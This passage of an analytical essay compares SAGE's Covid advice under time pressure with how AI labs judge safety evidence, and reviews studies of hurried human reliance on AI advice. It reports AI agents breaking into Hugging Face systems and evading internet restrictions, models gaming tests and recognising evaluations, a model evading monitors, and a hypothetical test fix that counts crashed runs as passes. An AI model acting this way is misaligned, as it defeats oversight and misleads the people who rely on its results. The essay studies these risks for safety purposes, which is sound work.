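SAGE's advice improved as time ran short, judging by the Inquiry's findings, which suggests that haste did not cause its main errors. The advisers adopted the influenza assumptions in January and trusted surveillance too much in February, which Hallett calls "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*. Between 10 and 16 March, under far more pressure, they went from waiting for a trigger to recommending action as soon as possible. The threat-rigidity thesis would instead predict that people become less flexible under threat.

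Poor data account for much of the underestimate of cases. Tests were scarce, reports arrived days late and Chinese figures were incomplete. Calm advisers with the same data would probably have underestimated cases too.

Old plans explain why SAGE thought mainly about shaping an epidemic instead of stopping it. The Morning Star's *Some ‘serious mistakes’* quotes the Commons committees' judgment that planning had been "too narrowly and inflexibly based on a flu model". The planners had made that mistake years earlier, so the pressure of 2020 cannot have caused it. That pressure could have made the plan harder to abandon, but SAGE was already relying on it in January.

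SAGE's advice also depended on the questions ministers asked. One defence of SAGE, made in a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), is that it assembled experts to answer specific questions from decision-makers, who were responsible for deciding. The minutes partly support this. On 27 February, the advisers noted that the best shape for the epidemic depended on an organisation's priorities, and the objective of keeping critical cases within hospital capacity did not appear plainly in the minutes until 16 March. Advisers cannot easily say when to act if nobody has told them what to achieve. But SAGE could still have told ministers how much harm a two-week wait might cause at each plausible growth rate.

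A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) rejects the defence that, without hindsight, the government was bound to be surprised by how far the epidemic had advanced by early March. SAGE's records from January and February already included rapid growth, some spread by people without symptoms and evidence that strict measures worked. Nobody could have known the true doubling time, but a cautious government could have planned for the shorter end of the range.

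Premature closure is the psychological explanation that best fits the events of February, and it can occur without time pressure. The decision on 11 February to stop discussing the key variables was sensible in itself, because SAGE could reopen the question if new evidence emerged. The judgment two weeks later that wider surveillance would add little is harder to defend, because SAGE had little confidence in its models and more testing would have provided new evidence.

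Haste better explains what the advisers and ministers left out in mid-March. SAGE recommended more social distancing on 16 March without reviewing in detail the option of switching measures on and off. A week later, all four governments entered lockdown with no strategy for leaving it, and without examining closely enough how closing schools would affect children. They concentrated on intensive care beds, much as Payne's students concentrated on the most likely outcome when they had 15 seconds. But the governments could have studied both questions in February, so although haste explains why they did not finish the work in March, it does not explain why they had not started it earlier.

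## How much time AI labs give to judging safety evidence

AI companies set their own release dates and decide how long anyone may test a model first, whereas the SAGE advisers could not choose how fast the epidemic grew. Rivals and investors still give the companies reasons to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they assess safety evidence, and outside testers and former employees have described how much time this work gets in practice.

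### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards once a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how the company decided whether that model had crossed any. Three specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. Another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision.

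The Alignment Stress Testing team's job is to find fault, so its members should be able to voice doubts more easily than the advisers Janis studied could. But everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the model, and only two people make the final decision.

The hardest question was whether Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Its test scores were roughly high enough that they no longer ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it already could with powerful enough scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks). In one test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

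A unanimous survey of 16 people is weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, the result would be compatible with about one employee in six disagreeing. The evidence would be weaker still if they had discussed the model together before answering. The respondents also lacked the long practice and clear feedback that skilled intuition requires.

Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as crossing the threshold would have required. The level of security that the threshold requires was already in place. These precautions were sensible because they reduced the harm that a wrong answer about the threshold would do. However, Anthropic published the report only after the model's launch.

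Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had worked under time pressure and had used the model to help repair its own tests. Labs rarely admit this directly, but the disclosure does not show how little time the staff had.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An internal Safety Advisory Group analyses safety test results. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions. In principle, the directors therefore cannot weigh a safety problem against lost sales.

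OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three uses of outside experts. Some run their own tests, some review OpenAI's methods, and some try the model on tasks from their field and score its answers. Testers of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, and some could read its written reasoning. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss model, outside reviewers spent several weeks on the company's methods, and OpenAI changed them in response to the reviewers' comments. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of their findings, but it must approve what they publish.

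Both companies use evidence from outsiders but make the decisions themselves. Testing early versions of a model can give outsiders more time. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. However, a model can change during the rest of its training, so a reassuring result on an early version may not hold for the released one. Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4.6 did better on biology tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy.

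Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. But a company can run a broad set of tests and still allow too few days to do them properly.

### From six months to a few days

Reports of short testing periods go back several years. The first three rows of the table cover models that OpenAI has since replaced.

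| Models | Reported testing time | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week | It did not cut corners |
| New OpenAI models (2025) | Days, sometimes less than a week | It still prioritises safety, using automated tools and tests of near-final models |
| New models from US labs (July 2026) | For some outside testers, days instead of weeks | – |

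Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety in one week. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that the company had squeezed the tests to meet its launch date and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Staff had begun preparing with dry runs weeks earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the launch had been "stressful for our teams".

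City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays the Financial Times's figures of six months for testing GPT-4 and a few days for the 2025 models. These figures alone do not show how much time pressure increased, because that also depends on how long the tests need. Automated tools may have made testing faster since 2023, but newer models can carry out longer tasks, which take more time to test.

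The most recent account, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, adds that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one test run out of 1,000, each run takes half an hour, and the lab allows ten runs at a time. A tester with sole access can complete 2,400 runs in five days and has a 91% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If four groups share the access equally and don't pool their results, each completes 600 runs and has a 45% chance. Four weeks of testing would raise each group's chance to 97%. If the misbehaviour never appears in a tester's runs, they will miss it whether they are calm or stressed.

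More time would not solve every problem that testers described. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Repeating a test may add little information if the model recognises it, just as waiting longer adds little in the drift-diffusion model when the evidence is weak. Chan also said that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, because the companies give them access voluntarily. Testers may therefore hesitate to complain that five days is too short.

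The days before a public release may also be the wrong period to measure, because a model can do harm earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, a lab needs to judge some of the evidence before it lets its own staff use the model.

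### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after about three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, an average of one every three and a half months if he did this throughout his time there. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

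Robinson saw the safety reports for many launches himself, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's impression. But it is only one person's account, and the published extracts do not include how many days staff had or which decisions they got wrong. Much of his criticism also concerns problems other than haste. He objects to "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. A company could use this method even if it spent twice as long on each release. Mint quotes him as blaming a culture of "unimpeded optimism", which could lead people to demand too much evidence of danger even when they have plenty of time.

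According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought that he should have stayed to argue for a different approach, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible.

OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. California's attorney general took a view closer to Robinson's the following month, alleging in a lawsuit that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

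### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, reported that the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees using it came across new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then used these failures to design new tests. Extra days with the old tests might not have helped, since OpenAI learned about the failures from using the model.

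In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This is the clearest evidence that researchers at a leading lab can stop a release, but it does not show how long anyone had to examine the model.

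Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones.

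Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay, whereas most of OpenAI's pauses that year followed something going wrong. Anthropic is using the six weeks to improve security and move technical staff to safety work, so the delay gives it more time to prepare for the next model, but not necessarily more time to judge it once it exists. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay, and that Amodei may extend the pause if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

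Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than the 14 days his company, Anthropic, has adopted. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much more capable model to develop its successors. His proposal exempts safety work, so the lab in the ten-day example, which wants its new model to run alignment research, could probably begin at once.

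These delays cost money while both companies were under commercial pressure. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes them racing towards stock market listings, and Anthropic's shares began trading 11 days before it announced its delay. Because the delays were costly, they are better evidence of caution than promises would be. Still, the companies chose when to pause and for how long, and Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company could end.

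### Assessors inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice. The attack involved hundreds of agents, and the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI.

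On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
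| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people. Together they could put in about 500 working days over four months, compared with 18 on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to the newsletter thezvi.

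Many researchers objected to the limits on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

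This disagreement affects more than convenience because the assessors may face a hidden profile, in which some of the information they need is known only to individual staff. A ten-minute conversation with one engineer could reveal something the assessors would not find in four months of reading official documents. Longer assessments will also inform the release decision only if the decision-makers wait for the results.

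### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured stress or the quality of judgment in these teams. OpenAI has acknowledged a stressful launch and Anthropic has acknowledged time pressure, but this doesn't show that anyone judged the evidence less well as a result. The public record is also uneven, because testers who had enough time have little reason to contact journalists, and companies benefit from announcing their pauses.

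To measure the effect, researchers could give similar teams different amounts of time to find flaws planted in test models. A lab could also re-examine its hurried verdicts a month later and count how many its reviewers changed, much as Cohen and colleagues suggested for drugs approved in December. Even a record of how many days testers asked for and how many they received would help show whether a five-day window puts them under time pressure.

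## Relying on AI advice when time is short

A reviewer with too few days can hand some of the work to an AI, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack did. The reviewer must then spend time deciding when to believe the AI. Most studies of how hurried people use AI advice involve small, quick tasks, such as matching faces or estimating how much of a tissue sample is tumour.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

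Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Justified reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Justified rejection |

The rate at which people agree with an AI adds together the two cells in the top row, so a rise in agreement proves neither kind of error. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

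| Reviewer | Right advice followed, of 80 | Wrong advice followed, of 20 | Total agreement | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| Hurried, follows more right advice | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
| Hurried, follows more wrong advice | 60 | 18 | 78 | 62 |

The two hurried reviewers agree with the AI equally often, but one has improved and the other has got worse. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* therefore treats reliance as good when it changes with the quality of the advice.

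Time pressure can make people less likely to ignore good automated advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did at least as well as it did. In a simulated task of spotting targets from a drone, time pressure also made people depend more on automated advice, which helped when the advice was highly reliable and did harm when it was not.

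### Seeing the advice first or answering first

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to act as doctors treating sick aliens. In each puzzle, participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its recommendations alone would have averaged 0.70.

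Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with timers that included a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. Those with timers could go over the 60 seconds.

| AI help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
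|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came first (*p* = 0.008). Even so, these participants' scores fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people who had no AI. The advice may have protected them, but this is uncertain because the group without AI was small. The difference between the two falls could be anywhere from roughly −0.02 to 0.26.

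Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance under time pressure, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve scores. It may help some people more than others. Participants who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more over-reliant half of participants scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first.

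Swaroop and colleagues counted as over-reliance every answer that matched a wrong or second-best recommendation, even though a hurried person could have chosen the second-best medicine without looking at the advice.

An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When advice came first, over-reliance on it rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer, which was not significant (*p* = 0.13). But people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared, which may have hidden a larger effect. If teams behave the same way, the habits they form before one deadline could affect the next review even when they have plenty of time.

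### Time before the advice and time after it

A deadline can leave people less time to form their own view, less time to check the AI's advice afterwards, or both. These two constraints may have opposite effects on how much people rely on the advice.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to make their final decision and how long they had beforehand. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision, while the effect of having less time beforehand depended on the task. One possible explanation is that people who have already answered need time to be persuaded, and otherwise keep their answer. A short checking period could then cause under-reliance, at least among people who already have a view of their own to fall back on.

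In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only the time people had before they received advice. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The system's verdicts improved accuracy at every time limit, and the improvement was largest when people had seen the faces only briefly.

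Following the system more after a brief look can be the right thing to do. If a person and an AI make independent errors and disagree on a yes-or-no question, then

odds that the AI is right = AI's usual odds of being right ÷ person's usual odds of being right

At 92.3% accuracy, the AI system is right 12 times for every time it is wrong. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time is right 4 times for every error, so when the two disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 (75%) that the system is right. If haste cuts the reviewer's accuracy to 60% (1.5 to 1), the system is right in 89% of disagreements. A reviewer who does not know the system's error rate cannot do this calculation.

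Hua and colleagues found signs that people relied on the system both too little and too much. People using the system were less accurate on average than the system alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct verdicts. They also did worse when the system was wrong, but it was wrong on only two of the 26 face pairs at each time limit, which is too few to measure over-reliance well. An earlier experiment with easier faces showed a similar pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

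Hua's experiment resembles a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, in which people searched X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. When automated advice came before the search, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without the advice. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people who had no advice. This supports letting people look for themselves first, although Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people scored about equally well in either order. Neither X-ray experiment found that time pressure improved overall performance.

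Letting people choose when to see advice does not solve the problem either. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared always showing people advice with showing it only on request, in a task with no time limit. In the first experiment, 80 people asked for advice on about 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its right answers.

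### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants had no special training. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

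| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

In a harmful switch, an expert's estimate started on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires, but moved to the wrong side with the AI. There were 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones. The average error still fell with the AI, which is possible because an estimate can move closer to the truth without crossing 25%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since every expert worked alone before using the AI.

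The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, but they did not make harmful switches more often. Their harmful switches were further from the truth under time pressure than without it (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4), though with 19 cases in each condition this could easily be chance. The AI may not have caused some of the switches, because experts often give different estimates when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI.

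The reliance score has a similar problem:

reliance = change from own estimate ÷ (change from own estimate + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

An expert who estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and revises to 30% scores 0.5, but one who moves away from the AI's estimate, to 10%, still scores 0.25. If time pressure makes estimates more erratic, the score could rise without experts trusting the AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same data differently and also found that the AI's estimate carried more weight under time pressure, though the experts' own estimates still carried slightly more. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which helps only if they mainly rejected its bad estimates.

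Counting how often people change their answers also misses cases in which the AI confirms a person's mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of ear infections in which almost no physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI agreed with it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Agreement from an AI also seemed to reinforce mistaken estimates among the 28 pathology experts, but less so under time pressure.

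### A model that helped repair its own tests

Unlike the people in those experiments, Anthropic's staff were judging the same AI that was helping them. Under time pressure, they used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own tests and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure its capabilities.

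Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker if the evidence came from software that the model had helped repair. Some of it may have come from elsewhere, since outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model. But Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, so finding no evidence of hidden goals is less reassuring than it would be for a model that was worse at avoiding detection.

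The company was more worried about later models. It warned that if they become more capable while schedules stay tight, teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". It said it was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it. The warning is a prediction and does not show that staff had accepted any faulty changes.

A model can cause this kind of harm without having bad aims. Suppose an engineer with an hour left accepts a model's suggested fix, which gets a broken test running again but counts every crashed run as a pass. The test no longer shows error messages, and it makes the model being tested look safer than it is. A mistake in testing software can affect every result that follows, whereas each mistake in the experiments on advice affected one answer.

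### Errors that hurried people would miss

Refusing AI help can also hurt performance. In the alien experiment, hurried people without it scored 0.51, while those who saw the advice first scored 0.74, even though they often over-relied on it.

AI help could matter even more when people have too much material to read. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of a model's behaviour, ten of which show a serious problem, and time to read 200. An AI can scan them all and flag 50. If the auditor recognises every problem they read, the average number they find depends on how they use the flags:

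| What the auditor reads | If the AI flags eight of the ten | If the AI flags none of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The 50 flagged and 150 others at random | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Only the 50 flagged | 8.0 | 0 |

An auditor who reads the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest finds four times as many problems if the AI is good, and loses little if it is useless or hiding something. The danger is that an auditor short of time will skip the random sample, because it seldom turns up anything when the AI is working well.

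Direct evidence on hurried people reviewing code or research with AI help is hard to find. The nearest comes from fact-checking, where Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that automation and human judgment were both valuable, but that showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit over automating some of the cases. If the same is true of safety reviews, a team short of time may gain more from deciding which checks to leave to an AI than from getting its advice on every one. The team would have to find out before the deadline which checks the AI does reliably.

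## Which effects would reach people judging alignment evidence

A lab can leave more than individual checks to AI. It can postpone much of its alignment work until AI is good enough to do most of it. People would then have to judge the results during the crunch period, when AI is speeding up AI research and decisions about stronger systems fall due. The research on time pressure and stress suggests an argument against waiting:

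1. In a crunch period, people who judge alignment evidence will have less time than the judgment needs.
2. Many of them will feel under threat.
3. These conditions make judgments of this kind worse, even when experts make them.
4. Nothing available at that point makes up for the loss.

If all four premises are true, people will judge deferred alignment work less reliably than they would have judged the same work earlier. Deferring could still be the right choice, because the work done later may be better.

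### Who would wait, and why

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes a qualified case for relying on later AI. Learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. AI that matched the best human experts at alignment research could do the work much faster. Carlsmith would start with research that people can check by experiment, then use it to improve ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. He thinks doing this frantically while AI capabilities grow explosively would be extremely dangerous, so he still wants developers to slow down.

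Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that a thorough understanding of alignment could take many years, which developers can't count on having because of competition. It proposes building about half a dozen separate ways of detecting misalignment, retraining the model whenever one of them finds a problem, and repeating until none does. Anthropic expects this to work for systems at about the level of human experts and to start failing above that level, by which point automated researchers should be able to help.

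The main doubts come from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs doing alignment research, even with no hidden aims, could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of the next model. They want AI to become reliable at the tasks people judge badly before anyone relies on it for those tasks. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks AI is rapidly taking over the work of carrying out research, but that for at least 18 months people will still have to choose directions and turn vague worries into precise questions.

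These writers disagree mostly about how hard the work is to check. Stress plays almost no part in their arguments, so the four premises add a separate reason for doubt.

### Whether there will be too little time

Nobody knows how fast a crunch would go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that AI companies already report faster research from using AI, but that there is no agreed way to measure how much of it AI has automated. A lab might therefore be well into a crunch before its leaders recognise it.

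Tadepalli also explains why progress could slow. If AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it already does but cannot take on new ones, the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. Judging safety evidence may well be one of those tasks. The judges would have enough time if the lab waited for them, but everyone else would have a reason to hurry them.

AI could free some of the judges' time by running the experiments, but it would also give them more results to judge. Suppose ten people work a total of 400 hours a week, with 300 spent on experiments and 100 on judging the 20 results, or five hours per result. If AI runs the experiments and produces 200 results a week, the team can spend all 400 hours on judging but has only two hours for each result. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers may have to rush through large quantities of AI-generated work. An AI could pick out the most important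 results, but the reviewers would then depend on its choice.

People judging alignment evidence could plausibly run short of time, but this isn't inevitable. Labs set most of their own deadlines, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could pause.

### Whether the judges will feel threatened

Acute stress lasts minutes or hours, so laboratory findings about it apply only to episodes within a crunch that lasts months. If a reviewer has three two-hour episodes in 100 hours of work, those episodes take up 6% of the time. They matter more if an important vote falls in one of them, but a group can often postpone a vote until the next morning.

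Months of worry and lost sleep could do a different kind of harm, and we can learn very little about it from hour-long experiments. Some people may also feel excited by a crunch, or confident of handling it. Nobody has measured stress in these teams, so the premise that many judges will feel under threat is a guess, and it is reasonable only for some of them, some of the time.

### Which alignment judgments experts can learn to make

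Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition requires valid cues and enough practice with good feedback. Some alignment work meets both conditions, and some meets neither.

| Task | Feedback | Grounds for trusting a quick expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the software for a test | Within minutes or hours | Good |
| Reducing a known failure, such as flattering users | A benchmark score within hours or days | Good for the score, weaker for behaviour elsewhere |
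| Finding a flaw that colleagues planted in a test model | The right answer, once the search ends | Good for similar flaws |
| Explaining an odd audit result | Sometimes, from a further experiment | Mixed |
| Predicting whether good behaviour in tests will persist in a stronger system | Late, or never | Poor |
| Combining all the evidence into one verdict | Late, or never | Poor |

The tasks with good feedback are also the easiest to automate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents, built from Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to fix one known failure at a time, such as deception or compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each fix was judged by its results on benchmarks chosen in advance. Anthropic considers such work comparatively safe to automate because it does not depend on fallible human judgment. If these tasks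 are automated first, people will be left with the judgments that give poor feedback, for which their experience has prepared them least.

Experience can even mislead people making those judgments. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lessons. Suppose a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. A reviewer approves it, nothing goes wrong for six months, and the reviewer becomes more confident in a method that failed. Training AI on human approval adds to the problem, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also be mistakes no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

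Anthropic was more optimistic in its plan. It had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is some evidence that the cues exist, but Anthropic could not have counted problems that nobody detected. In July 2026, OpenAI also reported failures that its tests had missed, although better tests might have caught them.

### Whether pressure would make these judgments worse

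There is no direct evidence on alignment reviewers. The studies of doctors conflict, and most gave doctors a written case that already contained the relevant facts. Alignment reviewers usually have to look for the facts, as patent examiners do. Patent examiners with less time searched less and granted more weak patents, so time pressure probably harms alignment judgments that depend on a search. The case that acute stress harms these judgments is weaker, because the average effects of acute stress on thinking are small.

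A judge with poor evidence also has little accuracy to lose. Suppose that half of all systems are flawed, that a reviewer treats both kinds of error as equally bad and that haste lowers *d′*, the measure of discrimination, by a quarter. The share of correct verdicts would then be:

| Evidence | Calm reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak test (*d′* = 0.4 when calm) | 58% | 56% |
| Stronger test (*d′* = 1.0 when calm) | 69% | 65% |

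Hurried reviewers do two percentage points worse than calm ones with the weak test, and four or five points worse with the stronger one. If nobody can yet predict how stronger systems will behave, judging the question early and calmly helps little. A hurried reviewer with the stronger test also does better than a calm reviewer with the weak one. If a crunch does bring stronger tests, this is the best argument for waiting.

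### What might make up for the loss

Some evidence will exist only during a crunch. Researchers can test alignment methods on today's models, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the results will hold for systems above human level. Reviewers may therefore have no work on those systems to judge earlier, in which case extra time before the systems exist would help no more than rereading the same file.

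Researchers can start other work now, including writing testing software, building collections of models with planted flaws and agreeing on rules for deciding. A month of this work may save only a few days later, but time could be much scarcer then. Early practice could also improve reviewers' judgment. Kahneman and Klein report that after one study identified the cues nurses use to detect infections in newborns, a follow-up study at a different hospital confirmed the findings and led to a training programme for new nurses. Reviewers could practise on planted flaws in the same way, as long as they do not assume real flaws will look like them.

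AI can also supply far more evidence than people could produce alone, but more evidence helps less when it all depends on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe and all rest on the same unproven assumption. Suppose the model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound model passes every paper's test, while a flawed one passes each test half of the time by luck. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has only about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that any model would then pass every test, the chance that the model is flawed is about 9%. It would still be about 9% after a thousand more papers with the same assumption.

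People are unlikely to get such calculations right by intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which expert statisticians chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition, although they knew the rules for calculating them. A team under time pressure may therefore judge better if it writes down how its pieces of evidence depend on one another, even with rough numbers.

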